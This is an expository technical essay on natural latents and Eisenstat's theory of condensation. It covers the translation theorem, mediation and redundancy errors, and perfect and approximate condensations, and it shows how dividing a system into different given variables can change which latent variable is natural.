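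The theorem needs at least two given variables. If X₁ is the only one, it has no other variable to depend on, so even a constant counts as a mediator. A copy of X₁ counts as redundant because X₁ determines it, but the constant doesn't determine the copy. The exact proof would fail at the step that requires a value of X₁ to conflict with a value of X₂.

If Λ mediates between more than two variables, the proof can use any two that each determine Λ′ and ignore the rest. If several pairs qualify, the pair with the smallest errors gives the best bound.

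### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent can take either role in the theorem. As a redundant variable, it is a function of every mediator. For any mediator M of the same given variables and any natural latent Λ,

H(Λ|M) ≤ (mediation error of M) + 2 × (redundancy error of Λ)

The natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains it. In the earlier example, A, B and C are independent fair bits, X₁ = (A, B), X₂ = (A, C), and A is the natural latent. Bob's latent variable might be a copy of X₁, a copy of X₂, or A together with an unrelated coin toss D. He might also scramble A by recording D and whether A equals D. A can be worked out from any of these. It can't be worked out from whether A equals D alone, but that record is independent of A and explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so it is not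 a mediator.

In general, no mediator is smallest in this sense. A copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ are both mediators, but usually neither determines the other.

A natural latent is a mediator, so every redundant variable (anything an observer could learn from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone) is a function of it. The natural latent is therefore also the largest redundant variable.

So two natural latents over the same given variables determine each other. In the exact case they can differ only in their labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If all their errors are at most ε, each has at most 3ε bits of uncertainty once the other is known. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* already stated versions of these results in 2024. The results are stronger than the comparison with Gács–Körner and Wyner common information, which implies that all exact natural latents have the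 same entropy, because two variables can have the same entropy and be otherwise unrelated.

The uniqueness holds only for a fixed choice of given variables. In the comments on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, an earlier version of the translation argument, one reply contrasts the features cats have in common, which are spread over all the world's cats, with one cat's genome, which is spread over that cat's cells. Both could be natural latents, but over different variables, so the theorem doesn't require them to match.

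The theorem also doesn't show that Bob has a separate concept corresponding to Alice's. If his latent variable is a copy of X₁, it contains A mixed in with B, and he may never have thought about A by itself. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that many minds and machines will represent natural latents explicitly. A system that predicts some variables from others through a narrow channel should tend to send the smallest mediator, to save space. A system that has to keep working when individual inputs fail should tend to rely on redundant information. Both are plausible but informal arguments about what learning tends to produce, and the proof doesn't depend on them.

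### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for coin flips is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂.

The bias is an exact mediator because the batches are independent given it. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

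The redundancy error from the second batch depends on the probability of each number of heads in the first batch given the number in the second. Each batch has 1,001 possible numbers of heads, so there are about a million pairs. A short script by Wentworth and Lorell sums over all of them and gives 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Carol gives that range a probability of about 6%, and the median is uncertain by up to 1 bit inside it, so the average uncertainty over all biases is roughly 0.06 bits.

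With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median. The bound counts the redundancy error twice, although the error from the first batch is zero. Counting the two errors separately, which the paper leaves as an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation of the uncertainty gives about 0.041 bits.

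The gap between 0.041 and 0.058 exists because the bound covers every possible mediator, not only the bias. If Bob instead used a copy of the second batch as his latent variable, his uncertainty about Carol's median would be exactly the redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

Here the exact bias determines the median, but the median doesn't determine the bias. The median indicates little more than which side of one half the bias is probably on. It accounts for less than 1 of the about 3.9 bits of mutual information between the two batches, so it is far from being a mediator. The exact bias isn't redundant, because neither batch reveals more than its first digit or two. The example therefore illustrates the general theorem, in which a mediator determines a redundant variable, but neither the bias nor the median is a natural latent.

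### Why only natural latents carry the guarantee

If Alice's latent variable is natural, Bob's determines it, because his is a mediator and hers is redundant. The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent variable is a mediator and is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use a copy of X₁, which is always a mediator, so Alice's latent variable must be a function of X₁. He could also use a copy of X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well. Alice's latent variable therefore satisfies the redundancy condition, and since it is also a mediator, it is a natural latent.

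The same argument works with errors. If Alice is guaranteed that Bob's latent variable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about hers, then X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε bits. Conversely, a redundancy error of ε guarantees translation only to within 2ε bits, even when Bob's latent variable mediates perfectly.

The converse applies only to a guarantee that covers every possible Bob. A particular Bob may happen to use the same latent variable as Alice, whether or not it is natural, and then they will understand each other. The converse also assumes that Alice's latent variable mediates, since otherwise a constant would satisfy the guarantee.

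*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives the argument for any number of given variables. Two agents, Alice and Bob, study a spreadsheet in which each column is a given variable and each row is an independent sample. Bob may use a copy of every column but one as his latent variable. This always mediates, because once those columns are known, only one column is still uncertain, so no dependence between columns remains. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of the remaining columns whichever one is removed, which is the weak form of redundancy.

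In the exact case, weak redundancy is also sufficient. Once Bob's latent variable is known, the values still possible for each column can occur in any combination. Changing one column at a time can turn any of these combinations into any other. No single change can alter Alice's latent variable, because the other columns determine it, so it has the same value for every combination. With more than two given variables, strong redundancy is stricter than the guarantee requires.

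Bob can be an agent who doesn't exist yet, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will carry over to the next theory. If the concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, it will be a function of the latent variables in any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains the dependence between them. Their motivating case is general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity under the right conditions. Even under those conditions, the two theories' predictions are only approximately the same, and the theorem as stated requires them to be identical.

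### What Alice and Bob must already have in common

Each step of the proof uses only entropies and mutual information, with no reference to a programming language, so the bound has no additive constant for a change of reference machine.

The theorem guarantees that a translation between Alice's and Bob's latent variables exists, but it doesn't provide the translation or limit how complicated it may be. If Bob's latent variable were an encrypted copy of Alice's, with the key included, it would determine hers exactly, even if decryption took longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

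Alice and Bob need the same predictive distribution over the given variables, but not a common language. The proof combines Alice's redundancy errors with Bob's mediation error in a single calculation, which makes sense only if both refer to the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where Bob knows more about these variables than Alice does, or has drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. They may disagree about everything else, and their shared predictions can be wrong. In principle they could settle a disagreement about X₁ and X₂ by experiment, but until they do, a very small difference can sometimes make the translation fail badly.

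A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objects that two agents hardly ever see the same data. Suppose one has seen spreadsheets A and AB and the other has seen B and AB. The first may want to tell the second something it learned only from A, and the second may have no latent variable for it. This is a fair objection to the theorem as a model of communication, because a conversation is often most useful when the agents' predictions differ. It is a weaker objection to the premise that the agents make the same predictions, because agents with different experience can still do so. Two doctors who trained on different patients may expect the same symptoms from the next one, though the theorem doesn't explain how they came to agree.

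Alice's and Bob's models each specify how that agent's latent variable depends on X₁ and X₂, but not how the two latent variables depend on each other. The 2025 proof needs no assumption about this, since its inequalities hold for any joint distribution consistent with both models. The earlier version used stochastic redundancy and had to assume that the agents' latent variables were related only through the data. Its guarantee was also weaker, because Bob could reproduce Alice's latent variable only up to some independent noise.

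Bob's latent variables, taken together, must explain all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. This excludes an agent who has noticed that two things go together and predicts one directly from the other without positing anything behind them. Such an agent's latent variable is in effect a constant. Its mediation error is as large as the entropy of an exact natural latent, so the bound holds even if Bob's latent variable carries no information about Alice's. If Bob explains most of the dependence, his mediation error is smaller, but it still enters the bound directly. Redundancy alone makes Alice's latent variable a function of Bob's. Hers must also mediate so that what gets translated accounts for all the dependence.

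The guarantee also requires a natural latent to exist, and often none does. The two fair bits from the previous section, which disagree 10% of the time, are an example. If Alice uses a copy of X₁ and Bob uses a copy of X₂, both latent variables mediate perfectly. Quine's worry is justified here, because the two agents make identical predictions even though Bob's latent variable leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, which contains only 1 bit. Alice could not get an exact guarantee by choosing a different latent variable, because these bits have no exact natural latent.

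Finally, Alice and Bob must divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, but they require only that the agents can agree on some division. They usually picture the two variables as separated in space or time, although the proof doesn't require that. In one of their examples, X₁ is the initial state of a random process and X₂ is its state much later. The part of the state that almost never changes is approximately a natural latent if the rest gets thoroughly mixed.

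The split matters because mediation and redundancy are statements about particular variables. Alice might divide a video into its first and second halves, while Bob divides it into the left and right sides of the screen. They could assign the same probability to every possible video and each have a natural latent, but the theorem wouldn't connect those latents, because changing the split can change the natural latent.

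## Condensation: extending the conditions from one latent variable to many

A single natural latent can describe only one pattern of sharing. It suits Wentworth and Lorell's example of a gas at equilibrium, where all the chunks have one thing in common, the temperature. In most collections of variables, different groups share different things.

Suppose three friends, Dana, Eli and Fay, each keep a record of coin tosses. All three saw a toss T, only Dana and Eli saw a toss U, and each friend also made one private toss. The records are X₁ = (T, U, P₁) for Dana, X₂ = (T, U, P₂) for Eli and X₃ = (T, P₃) for Fay. T is the only toss in all three records, but it doesn't mediate, because Dana's and Eli's records still share U once T is known. The three records therefore have no natural latent in the strong sense. The pair (T, U) mediates and satisfies weak redundancy, but treating it as a single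 variable hides that Fay knows nothing about U.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he set out in a 2025 paper, uses many latent variables and labels each one with the given variables it concerns.

### Notebooks tagged with questions

Abram Demski explains the idea in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a known list, and the clerks look up the answers in notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The arrangement is judged only by how little text the clerk has to fetch.

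A notebook with several tags holds what several answers have in common. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a notebook on differential equations can carry the tags of both subjects. If that material were copied into each subject's own notebook instead, the clerk would fetch nothing extra for a visitor who asks about one subject, but would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

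In the formal theory, the questions are the given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. Each non-empty subset A of the given variables has one latent variable Λ_A, which contributes to exactly the variables in A. Three given variables have 7 latents and 36 have about 69 billion, but nearly all of them can be constants (empty notebooks). The only strict rule is that the latents contributing to a given variable must together determine its value. For the three friends, Λ₁₂₃ is T, Λ₁₂ is U, the latents for single records are the private tosses, and Λ₁₃ and Λ₂₃ are empty.

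### The conditioned score

Say that one latent is above another if it contributes to all the same given variables and at least one more. T is above U, and both are above Dana's private toss. For a query about a set S of given variables, Eisenstat's conditioned score is

Score(S) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents above Λ_A)

where the sum covers every latent that contributes to at least one variable in S.

The entropies are conditional because the clerk never fetches a notebook without also fetching those above it. The fluid mechanics notebook can be written for a reader who has the one on differential equations. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which adds up the unconditional entropies. If U were a copy of T with a 10% error rate, it would add 1 bit to the simple score but only 0.469 bits to the conditioned score.

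Neither score can be lower than H(X_S), the joint entropy of the variables in the query, because the latents the clerk fetches are enough to reconstruct those variables. The table compares the scores, in bits, for three ways of filing the friends' tosses.

| Query | Joint entropy | A separate notebook for each record | One notebook for everything | Λ₁₂₃ = T, Λ₁₂ = U, private tosses apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
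| Dana | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fay | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Dana and Eli | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dana and Fay | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Pure compression measures only the last row, where one notebook for everything does as well as the sorted notebooks. In the other rows, the single notebook does worse because the clerk has to fetch irrelevant material. Separate notebooks do well when visitors ask about one friend at a time, so the desk has a reason to put shared information in its own notebooks only when visitors ask about several records at once.

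Compression can even favor encoding unrelated facts together. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski considers a weather diary in which each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy with equal probability. One day's weather has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but the best code that writes each day separately averages 1.67 bits. Encoding five days together takes only 1.6 bits per day, because their 243 possible combinations fit into 8 bits. But then looking up Tuesday's weather requires decoding the whole block. Condensation would give each day its own latent variable.

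### What a perfect score requires

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every possible query. Write L(S) for the list of all latents that contribute to at least one variable in S. The excess of the score over the entropy then splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

Score(S) − H(X_S) = [Score(S) − H(L(S))] + H(L(S)|X_S)

The bracketed part measures the dependence that remains among latents after conditioning on the latents above them. In a perfect condensation it is zero, so any two latents with neither above the other are independent given everything above them. This corresponds to the mediation condition. The last term is the information in the fetched notebooks that the answers don't determine. For a query about a single variable, it is zero only if that variable determines every latent that contributes to it. So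 a perfect condensation requires each latent to be redundant across its own subset of the given variables, but not necessarily across all of them.

With two given variables, these requirements can be met if and only if an exact natural latent exists. The two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time therefore have no perfect condensation either.

Three variables can fail in a new way. In a perfect condensation of three given variables, the size of the latent they all share follows from the probabilities alone:

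H(Λ₁₂₃) = I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|X₃)

For the friends, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the toss T. Now let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X₁ and X₂ share no information on their own, but given X₃ each determines the other, so the formula gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which can't be the length of a notebook. Information theorists call this negative interaction information, and Demski gives it as the reason some variables can't be condensed even approximately.

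The theorem from the previous section explains why allowing approximation doesn't help in this example. X₁ and X₂ are independent, so a constant mediates between them. Any latent that each of them determines to within ε bits therefore has an entropy of at most 2ε, and the same holds for the other two pairs. If ε is small, the shared notebooks are nearly empty, and answering a query about all three bits takes nearly 3 bits instead of 2. With long random strings in place of the bits, the excess grows in proportion to their length.

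### Why two perfect condensations agree

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables, with the same probabilities. Eisenstat proved that each of Alice's latents, together with all those above it, determines Bob's corresponding collection, and vice versa.

This follows from repeating the argument about mediators and redundant variables. Suppose one of Bob's latents contributes to X₁, X₂ and X₃. Each of these variables determines it. Alice's latents for X₁ and her latents for X₂ are independent given the latents that contribute to both, so the shared latents mediate between two collections that each determine Bob's latent. By the earlier theorem, the shared latents determine it too. Repeating the step with Alice's latents for X₃ shows that the latents contributing to all three variables still determine Bob's latent. A larger subset needs one more step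 for each extra variable.

The phrase "together with all those above it" is necessary. Alice might file U in the notebook for Dana and Eli, while Bob files a record of whether U equals T. Both condensations are perfect. Since T is a fair coin, Bob's entry alone carries no information about U, but together with T it determines U. The latent that contributes to every given variable has nothing above it, so it has to match by itself. The uniqueness of an exact natural latent is the special case where the only shared latent is the one at the top.

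### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Clustering problems show how the score distinguishes between models that make identical predictions. Suppose a process generates 36 points in the plane, in four clusters that form two groups. The centers of clusters in the same group are fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Within a cluster, the points are independent of each other.

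A sequential model generates each point conditional on all the earlier ones, so the random choice for each point contributes to that point and every later one. A query about the first ten points retrieves random choices whose total entropy is exactly the joint entropy of those points, but a query about the last point alone retrieves the random choices for all 36.

Another kind of model draws a single vector of random noise and uses a neural network to turn it into all 36 points. This model scores well on a query about the entire data set but badly on queries about small subsets, because every point depends on the whole vector, so even a query about one point requires retrieving all of it.

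A third model has latents for the parameters of the clusters. The shape contributes to all 36 points, each group center to the points in its group, and each cluster center to the points in its cluster. Each point also has its own noise. A query about the last point now retrieves only the shape, one group center, one cluster center and that point's noise. This model scores much better on most subsets.

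The score still isn't perfect, because one point doesn't determine the latents behind it. The point locates the cluster center only to within about the width of the cluster, and the group center less precisely. It gives almost no information about the shape, which an observer can judge only from several points. The excess is smaller for queries that include more points from the same cluster.

The example works partly because each point belongs to the same cluster every time the process runs. Eisenstat's contribution relation is part of the model and doesn't change with the data. If any point could belong to any cluster, every cluster center would have to contribute to every point, and a query about one point would retrieve all four centers.

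### When the scores are imperfect

Demski's example of a latent that contributes to everything is the bias of a coin, where the given variables are many flips of that coin. Even this simple case falls far short of perfect condensation. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag of ten, with biases of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A query about one flip retrieves the bias, which takes 3.32 bits, and the flip given the bias, which takes 0.73 bits on average. The total is 4.05 bits for an answer whose entropy is 1 bit. The excess arises because one flip barely narrows down the bias, whereas a thousand flips leave less than a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty about which coin was drawn.

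Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper, which he calls the objectivity theorem, covers such cases. It lets the proof of agreement use groups of given variables where the perfect case used single ones. If several groups each come close to determining one of Bob's latents, then Alice's latents that contribute to at least one variable in every group determine Bob's latent to within some error. To get this error, we add up the uncertainty about Bob's latent that remains given the variables in each group, plus a term for each step of the proof that measures how far Alice's latents are from being independent given those they share.

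In the coin example, the groups can be two batches of 1,000 flips. Alice's latents that contribute to both batches then determine Bob's bias to within 0.02 bits plus whatever dependence her latents leave unexplained. Her latents that concern only one batch are not needed to determine it.

Larger groups determine Bob's latent more precisely, but more of Alice's latents contribute to every group, so the theorem excludes fewer. Adding groups excludes more latents but adds error terms. In an imperfect condensation, some of the information in one of Bob's latents may have ended up in several of Alice's, and the theorem can then match his latent only with a somewhat larger collection of hers.

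This bound is hard to interpret without some idea of which groups to use. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat defines a stricter class of models, "almost perfect" condensations, for which the groups are easy to find. In slightly simplified form, there are three conditions:

- **Size:** only a limited number of latents are in use.
- **Reconstruction:** any set of given variables that includes more than k of those a latent contributes to determines that latent to within ε bits.
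- **Markov:** take two collections of latents, each of which includes everything above its members. Given the latents in both collections, the two have at most ε bits of mutual information.

The coin is acceptable because the reconstruction condition requires only that more than k flips be enough to reconstruct the latent variable, so a single flip need not be. The conditioned score is stricter, since a small excess on every query implies both the reconstruction and Markov conditions, even with k = 0.

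Eisenstat also calls a condensation well separated if, for any two of its latents, at least one contributes to more than k given variables that the other doesn't, with an exception for latents that concern a single variable. If both condensations are well separated, their latents are expected to match one to one, and each should approximately determine its match. If only one is, its latents should match groups of the other's latents. If neither is, a small set of latents in one should still determine each latent in the other.

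*Research directions in condensation* describes these results without full statements or proofs. *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, a talk abstract from September (Eisenstat, 2026), reports a proof that two models of this kind are approximately isomorphic under natural information-theoretic hypotheses. Like the translation theorem, this result is motivated by the observation that people and neural networks seem to share many concepts.

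Eisenstat's example of an almost perfect condensation uses dice from a bag in which each die has its own bias. Each observation could be the sum of two rolls, one from each of two dice, and the latents are the biases and whatever is specific to each observation. This works if every die contributes to enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of observations. Eisenstat admits that the example is somewhat artificial and that the definition involves several rather arbitrary choices, such as using one error bound for different quantities.

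The number k causes a more substantial difficulty because it sets both how many observations are enough to recover a latent and how much two latents' contributions must differ. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the details of a branch. The overall shape must be recoverable from points outside the branch, but if the branch is large, those points may give a poor idea of it. Random walks and magnets raise the same problem, since they have structure at every scale. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a looser notion of coverage, because a hundred points scattered across a region reveal more about its shape than a hundred points close together.

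### From condensations to natural latents and back

If a condensation's score exceeds the joint entropy by at most ε bits on every query, then for any set S of at least two given variables, the latents that contribute to two or more variables in S together form a weak natural latent over S, with errors of at most ε. This collection satisfies weak redundancy because each of its latents still contributes to at least one variable in S after any single variable is removed, so the remaining variables nearly determine the collection. It mediates between the variables in S because no other latent contributes to more than one of them, and the low score leaves little dependence among those other latents.

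One condensation therefore contains many weak natural latents. In the friends example, the collection is (T, U) for all three records but only T for Dana's and Fay's.

A strong natural latent requires more. Any single variable in S nearly determines the latents that contribute to all of S, so these always satisfy strong redundancy. They mediate only if they also nearly determine every latent that contributes to two or more, but not all, of the variables in S. If S has k variables and the latents common to all of S leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about these others, the mediation error is at most ε + kδ. Dana's and Eli's records meet the condition exactly, with (T, U) as their natural latent. The three records together fail it because T doesn't determine U.

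In the other direction, any strong natural latent yields a condensation. Let Λ be the latent that contributes to everything, make a copy of each given variable its own bottom latent, and leave all the other latents empty. If the mediation and redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, then

Score(S) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_S|Λ) + ε = H(X_S) + H(Λ|X_S) + ε ≤ H(X_S) + 2ε

with the sum taken over the variables in S. The first inequality uses mediation and the last uses redundancy. The excess is thus at most twice the original error.

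So condensation extends the theory of natural latents without changing its basic conditions. But it keeps some information that natural latents leave out, such as the friends' private tosses, because it has to reconstruct the given variables in full.

### The rules of the information desk

Like the translation theorem, the score leaves out the amount of computation needed, because the clerks can follow any instructions instantly. The score also counts fractions of a bit, such as the 0.73 bits for a single flip above, although writing down one flip takes at least a whole bit. Demski therefore considers information a less accurate measure of the bits actually needed in condensation than in compression, where the fractions can average out over a long file.

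Demski also finds the retrieval rules artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag. But "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" could count as a single, more complicated question. If the clerks could also choose which notebooks to fetch, they would retrieve the least by keeping a separately compressed answer to every possible question, and no shared concepts would emerge. Demski suggests taking storage into account too. Minimizing storage alone would mean compressing everything together, while minimizing retrieval alone would mean keeping separate answers. A theory of abstraction might lie between these extremes, but it would need a way to weigh storage against retrieval.

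When a perfect condensation exists, Eisenstat's version avoids a related choice, how to weight the queries. Every query already has its lowest possible score, so it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each one. Without a perfect condensation, lowering the score on some queries may raise it on others, and choosing the system of latents with the lowest total score would require these weights.

### Why the variables are "given"

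Condensation starts from a given set of variables, and any division of observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. This is why Eisenstat doesn't call the variables "observable". They also don't have to be directly observable. They may be things an agent has already come to believe in, or the internal activations of a neural network a researcher wants to understand. Demski prefers to think of them as questions of interest.

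The latents may contain information that the given variables don't. In the formal theory they can be defined over a larger space of possibilities, so a new concept doesn't have to be expressible in terms of the old ones. Agreement about the latents still starts from agreement about the given variables. *Condensation and relevance* notes that this requires agreeing that the variables exist, but not agreeing on the answer to every question about them. Two scientists can both recognize a thermometer reading as a variable before either has seen it.

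According to Demski, Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective because it suggests there is one universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat aims for an intersubjective theory that explains what different agents' concepts have in common without assuming a representation that is correct for everyone. Demski objects that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this aim, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to isomorphism.

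The objection is right for a fixed list of given variables with fixed probabilities. The intersubjective part is the choice of list. If Dana, Eli and Fay's questions had been about the five tosses T, U, P₁, P₂ and P₃ instead of the three records, the given variables would have been independent, and their perfect condensation would have had no shared latents.

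## Which redescriptions leave the latent variable unchanged and which replace it

Changing the list of given variables can change the latents even when the facts stay the same, as in the example of the friends' tosses. A definition is language-independent only if it gives the same answer under every change of description that preserves the facts. The definition of natural latents gives the same answer when a recoding renames the values of each given variable separately, but its answer can change when a recoding mixes the variables, even if every state of the system keeps its probability.

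### Renaming each variable separately

Suppose one-to-one functions g₁ and g₂ give new names to the values of X₁ and X₂:

Y₁ = g₁(X₁) and Y₂ = g₂(X₂)

The functions can be as complicated as anyone likes and need not resemble each other. Each combination of new names has the same probability as the combination of old names it replaces, and this remains true when Λ is included. The formulas for entropy and mutual information contain only probabilities, so each sum has the same terms as before, possibly in a different order:

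H(Λ|Yᵢ) = H(Λ|Xᵢ) and I(Y₁;Y₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

Every candidate for Λ therefore has the same errors as before, so a natural latent over the old variables is also a natural latent over the new ones. The argument works for any number of variables.

For the exact case, *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) draws the earlier links between values that can occur together as a graph, whose connected pieces are the values of the largest shared variable. Renaming changes the graph's labels but not its links. *Common Reconstructions in the Successive Refinement Problem with Receiver Side Information* (2016) notes that the shared variable depends only on the graph's shape and the total probability of each piece. How probability is spread within a piece determines whether that variable also mediates.

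The same kind of renaming can greatly change program length. For example, if r is a fixed string of a million random bits, we can rename every million-bit string by flipping its bits wherever r has a 1. This renaming is one-to-one because flipping the same bits again restores the original. It turns a string of a million zeros, which a very short program can print, into r, which needs a program of about a million bits. A random variable whose values are million-bit strings has the same entropy before and after the renaming.

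The renaming also changes the abstraction. In the earlier coin example, the sufficient statistic for a million tosses with 900,000 heads was the set of all strings with that many heads. After the renaming, the record looks like a run of fair tosses for nearly every choice of r. Its sufficient statistic is now the set of all million-bit strings, and the fact that nine in ten tosses were heads is part of the noise. The invariance theorem still holds, because the renaming amounts to a change of reference machine. But its constant is about a million bits, since the translator has to contain r.

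Carol could apply a similar renaming to her first batch of 1,000 flips without any such effect. The renamed batch still determines which side came up more often, and the second batch still leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

Some statistical measures of dependence change when a variable's values are renamed. Let X₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X₂ be its square. Their ordinary correlation is zero, although X₁ determines X₂. If we rename X₁'s values −1 and 1 as 1 and 2, the correlation rises to 0.87, while the mutual information stays at 0.92 bits. The maximal correlation that Karakasis and Saad use doesn't change, because it is the highest correlation between any function of X₁ and any function of X₂.

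Entropy is invariant under relabelling only for discrete values. The usual substitute for continuous quantities is differential entropy, which Karakasis and Saad point out is not invariant. Switching a length from meters to centimeters, for example, adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A redundancy error calculated from differential entropy for a continuous latent variable Λ would therefore depend on the units, so Λ has to be rounded first, which requires choosing how finely to round. Mutual information doesn't depend on the units because the change cancels out.

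### Three bits and three answers

A recoding mixes the given variables when a new variable depends on more than one of the old ones. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, so that the system has eight equally likely states. Each of the following pairs of variables describes the state completely:

- (A, B) and (A, C)
- (A, B) and C
- (B, A) and (B, C)

We can translate any of these descriptions into either of the others without losing information. The table compares three candidates for Λ under each split. Each cell gives the mediation error, followed by the redundancy errors from the first and second given variables, all in bits.

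| Given variables | Constant | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) and (A, C) | 1, 0, 0 | **0, 0, 0** | 1, 0, 1 |
| (A, B) and C | **0, 0, 0** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| (B, A) and (B, C) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | **0, 0, 0** |

If the two variables are (A, B) and (A, C), the natural latent is A, as in the earlier example. If they are (B, A) and (B, C), it is B by the same reasoning. If they are (A, B) and C, they are independent, so a constant mediates between them. Every redundant variable is a function of every mediator, so here only a constant can be redundant, and the natural latent is trivial.

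Suppose Alice's variables are (A, B) and (A, C), while Bob's are (B, A) and (B, C). They agree on the probability of all eight states, and each has an exact natural latent, which is A for Alice and B for Bob. But A and B are independent, so Alice can learn nothing about her latent from his. This is consistent with the translation theorem because B has a mediation error of 1 bit over Alice's variables, so the theorem allows 1 bit of uncertainty about A, which is A's full entropy.

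In the example above, A or B is the natural latent only when both given variables include it. The choice of variables can also change the natural latent when each part of a system belongs to exactly one variable. Suppose a computer memory stores two independent fair bits, A and B, in two cells each. If each given variable contains one copy of each bit, the natural latent is the pair (A, B). If one variable contains both copies of A and the other both copies of B, the natural latent is trivial. Moving one copy of A from the first variable to the second makes A the natural latent, while moving one copy of B from the second to the first instead makes it B.

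A gas is a less artificial example of the same effect. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the given variables are separate chunks of the gas, and the natural latent is approximately the temperature. If X₁ is instead the positions of all the particles and X₂ their velocities, the natural latent can change. In an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, the temperature affects how fast the particles move but not where they are, so X₁ and X₂ are independent. Their natural latent is therefore trivial, even though the temperature can still be estimated very precisely from the velocities.

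Each given variable sorts the states into classes, with two states in the same class if the variable has the same value in both. Renaming each variable separately leaves these classes unchanged, so it can't affect the natural latent. Mixing changes the classes, but some mixed descriptions still have the same natural latent. For example, we could replace B in Alice's first variable with a record of whether B equals C. Her variables would then be (A, whether B = C) and (A, C), which are still independent given A, so A is still the natural latent.

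### Making any even division the natural latent

The three-bit example generalizes to any yes-or-no property true of exactly half the states, provided all states are equally likely. The following construction is an illustration, not a published theorem about natural latents.

Let F be the property and let N be the number of states. Arrange the N/2 states where F is true in a rectangular grid, and arrange the N/2 states where F is false in another grid of the same shape. Let R be the row of the actual state in its grid and S its column, and define

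X₁ = (F, R) and X₂ = (F, S)

Together these variables identify the state. Each of them determines F, so F is redundant. Given F, every cell of the corresponding grid is equally likely, so the row and column are independent and F mediates between them. F is therefore an exact natural latent.

For example, F could be whether at least two of the bits A, B and C are 1. Four of the eight states have this property, so each grid has two rows and two columns. In every state, at most one bit differs from the majority value. X₁ can encode the majority value and whether A or B differs from it, and X₂ can encode the majority value and whether A or C differs from it. The majority value is then the natural latent, and A, B and C individually are not.

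Eight states can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, so 35 different one-bit variables can each be the natural latent under a suitable split. With ten bits there are 1,024 states and more than 10³⁰⁶ ways to halve them. Nearly all of these divisions have no description much shorter than a list of the states on each side. The two conditions include no measure of how complicated a property is, so they treat these divisions the same as A.

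Without the requirement that X₁ and X₂ be similar in size, the construction is even easier. Let X₁ be the property F alone and let X₂ be the entire state. Both determine F, and X₁ is fixed once F is known, so F mediates between them. This works for any property and any probabilities. If X₁ and X₂ are both the entire state, the natural latent is also the entire state. The conditions alone therefore require only that a natural latent be a function of the state, apart from irrelevant noise. Any substantive restriction has to come from the choice of split, and there may be good reasons to prefer some splits to others.

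### How much each choice can change

For any two reference machines, the invariance theorem limits the change in total program length to a constant that doesn't depend on the data, but no such constant limits the effect of changing the split. If the bits A, B and C are replaced with independent random strings of k bits each, the natural latent is A for one split, B for another and trivial for a third. Changing the split can therefore replace k bits of information with k unrelated bits, or with none, however large k is. The instruction for changing the split, such as "put the second string in both variables instead of the first", doesn't get longer as k grows.

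As files get longer, a fixed constant becomes a negligible proportion of the data. In the three-string example, however, A contains a third of the information in the state, and changing the split can replace A entirely as the natural latent, whatever the value of k.

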